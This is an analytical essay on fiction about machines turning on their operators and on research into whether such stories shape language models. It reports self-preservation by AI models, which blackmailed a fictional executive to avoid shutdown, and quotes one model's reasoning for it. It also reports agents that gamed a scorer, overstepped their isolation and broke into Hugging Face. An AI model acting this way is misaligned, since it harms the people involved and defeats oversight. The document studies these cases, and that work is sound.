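*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives Sable some advantages, including a lasting memory and an ability to think better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a retelling of the story changed some of these details, leaving out the memory for simplicity. It also says that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger.

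### What the reader knows

Concealment removes the big confrontation. Bowman has to listen to HAL plead while he pulls out the memory blocks, and Forbin can at least say "Never!" to Colossus, but in the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee only holds meetings. To an ordinary person, that ending would be a cheerful story about the end of poverty until the middle of 2030, when the AI kills almost everyone.

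Alfred Hitchcock used to explain suspense with the example of a bomb under a table. An audience that doesn't know about the bomb gets a few seconds of surprise when it goes off, but an audience that knows is tense throughout the conversation above it. Stories about machines that hide their intentions likewise need someone to tell the reader about the danger. Wilson's narrator, a soldier named Cormac Wallace, looks back from the end of the war, so readers know that the robot in the yogurt shop is attacking deliberately while its victims still blame a fault. Branwen's story and *AI 2027* use narrators who can see what is happening inside the machine. Gibson tells readers only what Case knows, which makes *Neuromancer* more of a mystery about an employer.

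A machine that hides its aims perfectly behaves like a friendly one until the end, so readers have to take the narrator's word for its motives. Forster, by contrast, let readers compare Kuno with the ferns, and Sheckley's birds revealed their motives by staying out of the factory. A reader who saw only Agent-5's record would probably trust it, as the committee does.

### Whether governments would hand over so much

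Some critics find the people in these scenarios less believable than the machines. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna says that "you can’t just drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures" because those structures have evolved over decades. Another critic, quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, points to the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

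Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of *AI 2027*, has always said the scenario is one possible future, not a prophecy, according to eWeek. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that, at publication, 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and their median estimates had been somewhat later. These caveats are a fair answer about dates, but they don't explain why officials would let an AI run so much of the government.

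In *AI 2027*, the government comes to rely on Agent-5 gradually. Officials try it, find it more useful than any employee they have ever had, and give it more to do. *AI 2027* says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Inertia would help by giving people longer to catch Agent-5 in a lie. But Consensus-1 is in no hurry, and an office that takes years to adopt a system may also take years to give it up.

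The committee that had to decide about Agent-4 thought it had two months. The *AI 2027* team has since proposed a deliberate delay. Rodriguez and Cox describe its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and spend a cautious decade learning to control AI before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one.

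## How authors make the turn believable

Some critics found the officials in *AI 2027* harder to believe than its machines, and novelists face the same complaint. Readers who accept a talking computer will still ask why nobody noticed the danger or shut it down. Authors have found several ways to settle these doubts.

### Before anything goes wrong

Readers first have to believe that a machine could outwit a person. Authors usually persuade them by having it do something harmless extremely well. In the film *2001*, Poole is playing chess against HAL when HAL tells him he has missed a checkmate and recites the moves. Poole looks at the board, says HAL seems to be right, and resigns. Viewers learn that HAL can see further ahead than a clever man, and that Poole is used to taking HAL's word.

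Using chess to show that a machine is capable is slightly unfair, because skill at chess doesn't carry over to much else. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov with no information about the human body. Viewers assume that a machine that is good at one difficult thing will be good at all of them. An author can also make the machine so capable that the plot becomes harder to believe. Ellison's AM can rebuild a man's body however it likes, so it is odd that two starving people can kill three others before it reacts.

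Many of these stories begin with a small slip that nobody follows up, because if the machine were obviously dangerous, readers would wonder why the crew stayed aboard. The first warning therefore needs a dull explanation. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL names the wrong square for his queen during a chess game and Poole doesn't correct him, although this may simply be the screenwriters' mistake. When a computer on Earth later disagrees with HAL about the antenna, HAL says this "can only be attributable to human error" and that similar problems always have been.

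That is a good argument. If people had caused 999 of the last 1,000 such disagreements, an engineer who always blamed people would almost always be right, though not in the case the story describes.

The excuse is believable about once. After two or three more warnings, readers who know the genre will see the danger long before the experts do, and will think the experts stupid rather than unlucky. Hogan takes this risk with Krantz's irritable answer to the colonel, but the scene stays believable, partly because the plan provides for an attack anyway.

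### Motives and switches

Readers may also wonder why a carefully built machine would hurt anyone. If the computer is simply evil, they will wonder who would build it. Giving the machine conflicting orders lets the author spread the blame among people who each did something sensible. Floyd's report in *2010* traces HAL's conflicting orders to a presidential demand for secrecy. In *HAL, A Prompt*, Olivares Rivera compares HAL's position to what schizophrenia researchers call a pragmatic paradox, which involves contradictory commands.

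Clarke later has his characters try being honest with HAL instead. The crew's only safe way home will probably destroy HAL, and some of them would rather not tell him. Dr. Chandra insists on telling him the whole truth and letting him decide. HAL accepts the danger and helps them. The scene is satisfying, but it is weak evidence that honesty would work, since Clarke invented both HAL's breakdown and the remedy.

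Conflicting orders are a weak explanation because they could lead to almost any behavior. Asimov's Speedy, pulled two ways, runs in circles. Another machine might stop and ask for instructions, or reveal the secret it was told to keep. A contradiction explains why the machine can't obey everybody, but not why it would start killing people. In the first novel, Clarke makes HAL afraid of being disconnected, which supplies the motive. The sequel is less convincing partly because that fear is almost absent.

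Readers who accept the motive will still want to know why nobody switches the AI off. The usual answer is that people would lose something vital, such as their air aboard *Discovery* or their defences in *Colossus*. In the briefing scene on the Baen Books website, Krantz makes this part of the test on Janus. If the only way to control Spartacus were to make the station uninhabitable, he says, the lesson for Earth would be "a very dismal one indeed."

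People can also depend on a machine for their records. P-1 has copies of itself in nearly every computer in the United States, so removing it would presumably mean stopping and wiping thousands of machines that other people need for their work. This is less exciting than a shortage of air because losing records does harm slowly.

Dependence on the machine can make its builders look foolish. Janus has a standby power plant, and any competent engineer would probably want a similar backup, so readers may ask why *Discovery* has so little. In the novel, the ship keeps running without HAL's higher functions, so the crew needed his mind less than they seemed to. Jones has the best excuse, since the Americans in his novel leave out the off switch on purpose.

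### What the reader is allowed to see

An author can make readers sure that the machine means harm by telling them what it is thinking, as Clarke does in his chapter about HAL. Kubrick shows viewers only what HAL sees. In the film, Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL where he can't hear them. The camera pans silently between their mouths through the pod window. Viewers work out that HAL is reading the men's lips, but nobody tells them what he concludes.

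In *Orga is not Mecha*, an article about the harm done by reading such stories literally, Heffernan (2023) contrasts Clarke's novel, which offers technical explanations and clear causes and effects, with Kubrick's film, which the director refused to explain definitively. A machine whose thoughts appear in good English soon sounds like a person, and Clarke has to compare HAL's trouble to human guilt to make it understandable. If the machine's thoughts are hidden, some viewers will see a murderer and others a faulty computer, and the author has no grounds to reject either reading.

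Authors also risk making the turn seem silly. Flat official language, like the text on a hospital monitor, helps because it doesn't sound exaggerated. In the novel, the three hibernating men die as air rushes out of the ship, but in the film HAL just turns off their life support. Viewers see lines go flat on a chart and a sign change from "LIFE FUNCTIONS CRITICAL" to "LIFE FUNCTIONS TERMINATED".

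Hogan writes nearly a whole chapter in this style. His officers discuss "Emergency Orange", which means they have lost by their own rules, and "Emergency Red", which means evacuation. Krantz ends by assuring them that the plan covers even possibilities too remote to be worth considering. Hogan then explains that the officers took this to mean the planners have covered everything they can think of and hope to God they haven't missed anything. The explanation is funny, but it suggests that Hogan didn't trust readers to notice the fear for themselves.

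Flatness can also be boring. Heffernan repeats a story from the magician James Randi about the premiere of *2001*, which included an eleven-minute scene of an astronaut jogging round the ship. Kubrick wanted the scene to convey the tedium of space travel. According to Randi, Clarke left in tears at the intermission. Kubrick cut the scene before the general release.

Finally, an author can let the machine act first and explain it afterwards. This keeps up the suspense and reassures readers that the machine had some reason. It works best when readers already have the facts the explanation relies on. In "Watchbird", Sheckley mentions the undefined term "living organism" early, so Gelsen's explanation of the rebellion feels like the solution to a fair puzzle.

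Floyd's report in *2010* is less fair. It came out fourteen years after the film, and part of its diagnosis is a "Hofstadter-Möbius loop", a term Clarke invented and no viewer could have guessed. Olivares Rivera thinks "Hofstadter" refers to the physicist Robert Hofstadter, but Clarke may well have meant Robert's son Douglas, who had published a famous book about self-reference in 1979. Whichever Hofstadter he meant, the name makes the diagnosis sound more explanatory than it is.

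Olivares Rivera also says that readers and audiences did not learn HAL's motives until the sequel. That is true of people who had only seen the film, but the 1968 novel already had a chapter explaining those motives. When an explanation comes late, people compare it with whatever they have made up in the meantime and with the author's earlier version.

### Minsky, Good and the technical advisers

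Readers and viewers also believe more of a story if the parts they can check are right. Clarke and Kubrick worried about this because they were writing about space travel while real spacecraft were on their way to the Moon and Mars. Kubrick asked Lloyd's of London about insurance in case a Mars probe found something that spoiled the plot. He also drew up a hundred questions about the astronauts, including what they ate for breakfast and whether they slept in their pyjamas.

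Heffernan reports that companies such as Boeing, Honeywell and Bell Telephone offered expertise and props in return for having their products in the film. IBM withdrew its support when it learned what the computer was going to do.

Kubrick's advisers on computers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, and I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes. But the memories Minsky recorded in 2011 don't much support the idea that HAL was an expert forecast.

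In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky says Kubrick first came to see him about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring laboratories to find out whether computers could draw much of the film. He decided they couldn't, and artists drew the flickering displays on the ship's screens by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky told him their voices would be very good, but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

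HAL obviously understands every word, so Kubrick used only half of the forecast. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky says that Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", and that all Minsky knew about HAL was little more than that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. He did learn something about individual scenes. In *I created part of 2001*, he recalls sketching the pod's mechanical hands, probably on the back of an envelope, and says that Kubrick built them exactly as he had drawn them. His visit lasted about three days.

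Stork, who edited *HAL's Legacy* and interviewed Minsky around 1999, gives him much more credit. He writes that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's look and its vision of computing. The two accounts can both be true, because Minsky could have shaped how the computer looks and talks without having any say in why it kills people. Minsky was also remembering events from more than forty years earlier.

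Good's part is harder to reconstruct, because Heffernan says that Kubrick consulted him but not what he advised. Good had thought about the danger, though. In an article of the mid-1960s, he wrote that the first machine cleverer than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. In the novel, Clarke named both Minsky and Good as the men who had shown in the 1980s how networks of artificial nerve cells could grow by themselves.

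Kubrick claimed expert support for one idea about HAL's character. In an interview that Heffernan quotes, he said most advanced computer theorists thought a computer that was cleverer than people and could learn from experience would inevitably develop feelings such as fear, love, hate and envy. That is a much bolder claim than Minsky's remark about voices, and support from a few impressive theorists would not prove it.

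People also credit Minsky with helping Hogan on *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, although his contribution is hard to establish. This matters less in Hogan's case because Krantz explains his reasoning about Spartacus step by step, and his officers object as he goes. A reader can judge whether cutting the power to one node should make a machine worry about the others without knowing who suggested the idea.

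### Why a convincing story can be unlikely

None of these devices makes the events of a story any more probable. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the mistake of treating fiction as evidence long before he and Nate Soares invented Sable. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he first named it in a talk in 2003. He set out the argument at length in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that more than half the time he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, they immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

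Yudkowsky objects that even a careful science fiction writer has to tell a story, and a story can't contain a range of possibilities. A novelist has to choose specific details even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45 per cent.

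Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the work in answering a hard question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. He measures this work in *bits*, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Thirty-three bits can pick out one person from everybody on Earth. He suggests that a future as specific as *The Matrix* might take a hundred bits to establish, and that ninety-eight of those should go into making it worth considering at all. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether machines will put us in capsules is considering that future without the evidence needed to single it out.

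The essay draws on the older point that two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, though people often judge otherwise when the extra detail makes a better story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave higher figures.

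A machine's turn against its operators is also a conjunction of events. Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes five steps and that each has a 0.8 chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Most people would call each step likely.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can predict what its operators will do. | 0.8 | 0.80 |
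| It learns that they may switch it off. | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Its goals give it enough reason to prevent this. | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| It controls something that could stop them. | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| It uses that power instead of arguing or giving in. | 0.8 | 0.33 |

Each step is likely, but the whole sequence has only about one chance in three. If the author adds that the machine begins by faking a fault in an antenna, and the chance of that method is 0.1, the story becomes much easier to picture, but its probability falls to about 0.03.

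The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, by making machines seem safe because HAL's story is improbable. Suppose the machine has ten equally likely ways to begin turning, and the antenna is one of them. Ten novels could each describe a different way and have only about a 0.03 chance of coming true, but the chance that the machine turns in some way would still be 0.33.

Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if the steps are more closely connected than they look. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With an even chance at each, Trump would have had about a 2 per cent chance of clearing all six, which he did. Yudkowsky later used this as an example. A candidate who has survived three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should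 go up. Similarly, a machine that predicts its operators well is more likely to learn about the switch. If the four later steps each had a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole sequence would be about 0.65, almost twice the earlier figure.

### What a story can show

The usual defence of these stories is that an author can show how something would work without claiming that it will happen. One coherent story is enough to cast doubt on the claim that a computer can't be dangerous while its crew are free to disconnect it. HAL, for example, gives Bowman exactly what he asks for and uses the time to kill the men Bowman is trying to wake. A critic then has to say which step would fail. Engineers imagine accidents for the same reason, and nobody accuses them of predicting a particular failure.

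This defence covers only the steps that would work outside the book. Krantz's reasoning about power cuts holds up fairly well there. "Answer" is no evidence about whether a new machine could protect its switch, because the lightning that saves Brown's computer from its engineer wouldn't work outside the story.

Yudkowsky would reply that people rarely take only the mechanism from a story. Hardly anyone treats *The Terminator* as a prophecy, but people do treat it as a case from history, as if its nuclear war had happened on another planet. He once caught himself doing this. When somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky protested that the character was crippled by the loss of most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

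The political scientist Isabella Hermann takes the criticism further in a paper in *AI & Society*, where she argues that science fiction writers are staging dramas for a human audience, not assessing a technology. They make their machines autonomous or humanlike because the drama needs it, regardless of what real machines can do, and the machines often stand for something else. In an earlier piece, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she reads the film *Ex Machina*, about a female robot and the men who test her, as a story of suppression and deception. Heffernan quotes her warning that it "can be problematic" to use such familiar plots to teach the public about AI. Hermann would rather people worried about governments and companies using AI to score, watch and exploit them.

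This is a useful warning about characters like Čapek's Robots, who are plainly workers as well as machines. It applies less well to Krantz's briefing, where the nodes and substations seem to be meant literally.

Heffernan goes further and argues that today's fear of rogue AI comes from fiction that scientists took literally. Her main example is *Erewhon*, which Turing cited when he predicted that machines would take control. She points out that Butler's Erewhonians debate for years whether to destroy a mangle, a device for wringing out laundry, and that Butler called the argument about machines a "specious misuse of analogy." In her view, the AI industry's fear of its own machines is a way to avoid thinking about the damage the industry does to society and the environment.

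Her complaint is fair against anyone who offers a novel as proof. But where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is right. Omohundro's argument that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off doesn't depend on Butler, so a critic has to find a flaw in the argument itself. Her claim about unconscious motives would also be very hard to test.

### Effects on public debate

Hermann's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction* cites a German survey from 2019 in which 76 per cent of people had heard of the Terminator, more than of any other fictional machine with AI. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, says that British news media favour pictures of the Terminator for articles about AI safety.

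The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 participants, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The participants thought storytelling itself was part of the problem, because stories need conflict and a perfect world makes a dull story. Film studios also prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. But in a press release about the report, the organisers say that Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, and they contrast the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat.

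The Royal Society report describes how frightening stories could distort public debate. People may worry about humanoid robots and overlook biased decisions, lost privacy or fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping plot. Politicians may regulate a danger that doesn't exist because they believe in it or because their voters do. The public may also reject a technology that would have helped them. Hopeful stories can also do damage by raising expectations that nobody can meet.

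These are mostly the judgements of the people who took part, and the report doesn't measure how much any film changed a law or a vote. Its contributors wrote in 2018, when they could describe much of what happens in fiction as decades or even centuries away. The Royal Society has since archived the project's page and notes that it may not give the Society's current position. Which fears count as false depends on what the machines can do, so that part of the report needs rechecking as they improve.

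For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), Hudson, Finn and Wylie interviewed technologists and writers, held a workshop, and led an analysis of almost a hundred recent works to find themes that might matter for policy in the near future. Using so many works is sensible because it makes it harder to mistake any single plot for a forecast.

At one of the Royal Society's workshops, participants also compared AI with nuclear power, which the public had associated with mushroom clouds from the beginning. Some thought the resulting fear had been partly helpful, because it pushed the people who built and ran reactors to make safety part of their working culture.

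## Language models that have read these stories

The Royal Society's workshops discussed how stories about dangerous machines affect the public. The same stories may now affect machines too, because developers train AI systems on them. A *language model* is an AI system that learns to predict text. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of general writing, in a stage called *pretraining*, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. The pretraining text includes novels, film summaries and years of online argument about HAL and the Terminator.

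### How a story could shape a model

Suppose a passage ends as a technician reaches for a computer's off switch. To predict the next sentence, a language model has to identify the kind of text. In a maintenance manual the computer shuts down, while in a thriller it locks the door. A model that can continue both passages can write the part of a computer that accepts shutdown or one that resists it.

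*The persona selection model*, a paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, builds a theory of AI assistants on this ability. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many human-like characters. The assistant that users talk to is one more character, which further training refines without fundamentally changing its nature. The theory would explain why Claude also began to sabotage safety research when Anthropic trained it to cheat on programming tasks. Perhaps it had learned to play the sort of character who cheats, and such characters tend to do other bad things.

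A language model might expect a thriller after reading just a few details, even though thrillers are rare. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 texts about an AI working in an office, 1,000 are thrillers. Half the thrillers mention both a plan to shut the AI down and the guilty secret of the man in charge, but only one in a thousand of the ordinary texts does. Both details therefore appear in 500 thrillers and 99 ordinary texts, so a model given a text with both should put the chance of a thriller at about five in six.

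An AI system is *misaligned* if it acts against what its developers or users intend. If models behave like the AIs people have written about, warnings about misaligned AI could help to produce it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this *self-fulfilling misalignment* in *Alignment Pretraining*, borrowing the phrase from the researcher Alex Turner. Gwern Branwen had already used the idea in his story about an AI that reads about the villainous Clippy and begins to behave like it.

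### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested sixteen leading models in scenarios involving corporate sabotage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the most famous scenario. An AI has a goal to pursue and access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair.

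Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 per cent of runs by threatening to tell his wife. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

The threat appears strategic, since it would have been pointless if Kyle had already confessed to his wife. The AI also discovers the danger in records it needs for its work, much as installed computers do in fiction.

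Anthropic built the scene to make blackmail tempting, so the 96 per cent is not an estimate of how often AI systems blackmail people. The company said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". The figures may still be accurate, but the researchers chose their plot partly for its effect on an audience, as a novelist would, and this matters if models respond to plots.

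### Anthropic's explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started with three hypotheses about why Claude resorted to blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it, or the training that made Claude more capable might have. The third hypothesis was that the safety training had a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it faced an unfamiliar situation.

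They now think the gap between Claude 4's safety training and the test was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test Claude was working alone with an email account. They think Claude took the prompt for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI that had a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training seems to have taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, and to have had less effect on how it plays other characters.

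The researchers also had an AI write clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's *constitution*, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a model fresh from pretraining on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of a word), then gave it some general chat training. It misbehaved significantly less than a model that had received only the chat training. The Next Web says the characters in the stories face the same kinds of predicament that Claude did, but Kutasov and colleagues say the stories were not specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in their tests. That makes the result more interesting, because the model wasn't just learning the right responses to those tests.

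A larger set, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate of an experimental model (not Opus 4) from 65 to 19 per cent. About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology mattered, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

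They also followed several models through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good responses. Misbehaviour fell during this stage, and they took this as a sign that neither kind of later training had caused the problem. But they used only exercises meant to make a model harmless, so the result is little evidence for or against the second hypothesis, that capability training is to blame.

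Other kinds of training data worked better than stories. Claude Sonnet 4 originally misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over three tests. Training it on examples in which an AI refused similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent, but when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In the most efficient training data, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself was tempted.

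According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is less reassuring for the first models to achieve it, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on scenes built like the test. In very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

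Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. This is an inference, because they did not test it by removing science fiction from a model's pretraining data. The success of the new stories doesn't settle the question either, because they could have worked wherever those expectations came from.

Anthropic made the claim more firmly on social media, saying it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The press then simplified the claim further, as in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

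### Changing what a model reads

A more direct way to find out how text about AI affects a model is to retrain the model from scratch on different text. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models are far less capable than the best ones, but each still took about 20,000 hours of computing on an expensive chip.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on the same text with most writing about AI filtered out, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations making the misaligned choice for one model and the aligned choice for the other.

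The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from material on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one, the model is in the position of Agent-4, designing its own successor, and must choose whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers held out the rest to test whether any effect would carry over to situations not in the documents.

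| What the model read | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered text and misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered text and aligned examples | 9% | 6% |

Of the models in these studies, the filtered model came closest to one trained without fiction about AI. It chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model, so something in the writing about AI seems to have made the unfiltered model worse. But the filter flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and it removed safety research and general discussion of AI along with the fiction. The artificial documents were just as mixed, with science fiction and film plots alongside research papers, news articles and lectures, so neither comparison shows how much of the effect came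 from fiction.

The misaligned examples give surprisingly weak support to the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment. They raised the rate by six points on the situations they described but did not raise it on the held-out questions. A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent could mean that the model had no preference.

All four models then went through the same further training as assistants, and the one with the misaligned examples came out better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. But timing seems to matter. When they added misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the damage persisted through the further training.

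The aligned examples had a much larger effect, which persisted after further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it, and training data with nothing about AI would contain no examples of that decision.

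Tice and colleagues also tried fiction by itself. They took out-of-copyright novels and added a well-behaved AI to them, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a happy and steadfast AI companion. They also produced nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from a loyal friend in a story to a decision about deceiving its developers.

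This seems to conflict with Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's stories were not about the test situations either. The difference may come from the size of the models or from the stories. Kutasov and colleagues' stories narrate the AI's reasons and state of mind, whereas the AI in a rewritten classic is often a minor character. Nobody has yet tested both sets of stories on the same model to find out.

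It is also unclear how long such lessons last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 artificial documents to teach a model compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training. Their documents contained no rebellious machines, so the study doesn't replicate the others. Anthropic's models and those of Tice and colleagues kept their improvement through further training. This may be because Tice and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much artificial text, and because Anthropic's further training pushed in the same direction as its documents.

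### Whether the model needed the stories

A machine may have a reason to stop people from switching it off whether or not it has read a novel, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. The same would be true of the computer at the mountain observatory and its star catalogue. The appendix to *Teaching Claude Why* quotes a model arguing this way before it blackmails Kyle. The model reasons that its primary goal is to serve American interests and that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability".

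The quotation doesn't show whether the model is working out what to do or writing a speech for a character who is, because the model also learned from text how to argue. Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions of the argument are common online, and so are stories in which clever machines explain themselves before doing something terrible.

The effect of the AI's name is weaker evidence for the story than it first appears. A machine that only weighed its goals should behave the same under any name, because the goal and the threat don't change. But safety training may have given the model a reluctance to harm people, like the further 40 that kept the observatory's computer from locking the door, and this reluctance may be stronger when the model is playing Claude. The instrumental reason could then be present under every name but outweigh the reluctance more often under the others.

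*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, offers two more explanations that fit the data. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to create it.) The model may have learned from stories about *people* who blackmail each other, and taken the role of an employee about to lose his job. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it inferred that blackmail would serve that drive. In either case, the critic argues, many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

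A commenter replied that the experiments at least make pretraining a plausible source, because they show that changes to it affect behaviour even after further training. The same commenter thought the scene itself probably mattered too, since it is full of "Chekhov's guns", details that seem to be there only so that somebody can use them later. (Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage unless someone was going to fire it.) The affair that turns up in the inbox of an AI facing shutdown is one such detail.

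That reply seems right but incomplete. Pretraining probably contributed to the blackmail, but Anthropic publicly made the narrower claim that writing about evil AI caused it. To test that claim, somebody would have to remove the fiction about AI from the training data and keep the safety research, then do the reverse, and compare the results in models capable of blackmail. This would currently be very expensive.

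The critic also argues that a superhuman AI, much cleverer than Claude, could work out for itself that power is useful. A model that is good at programming can see that editing a test will let it pass, without reading a story about a programmer who cheats. If that is right, stories matter most for systems that are clever enough to carry out a scheme but still rely on other people for the idea.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

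In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs and capture hidden "flags" as proof. No one had scripted the break-in at Hugging Face to see what the agents would do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, though the agents were supposed to be working in isolation. Within hours the agents had found a general way to cheat. They then worried, mistakenly, that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, and spent days trying to fool it. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

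METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer rather than stealing answer keys." Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, says that agents also gave this reason most often in their written reasoning. Some sought login details or solutions to particular tasks. The agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Ajeya Cotra, another investigator, compares the agents to students who have stolen an answer key, except that the agents kept going after they had the answers (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

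The agents were planning around a scoring program that could stop them from succeeding, but they don't seem to have been trying to stay switched on. Unlike HAL, who thinks that disconnection is death, some "sacrificial" agents deliberately ended their own runs to set off tripwires so that the others could learn how the scorer worked.

It is hard to find a novel that would have taught the agents this. Training that rewards high scores is a more obvious possible cause, though the investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to what the agents did and thought around the attack, nearly all within a single week. The agents' stated reasons may also be incomplete. The case can't show why Claude blackmailed Kyle, since it involved other models in a very different situation, but it does suggest a limit to what better stories can fix. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would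 not stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards if its training encouraged it.

### Which stories to write

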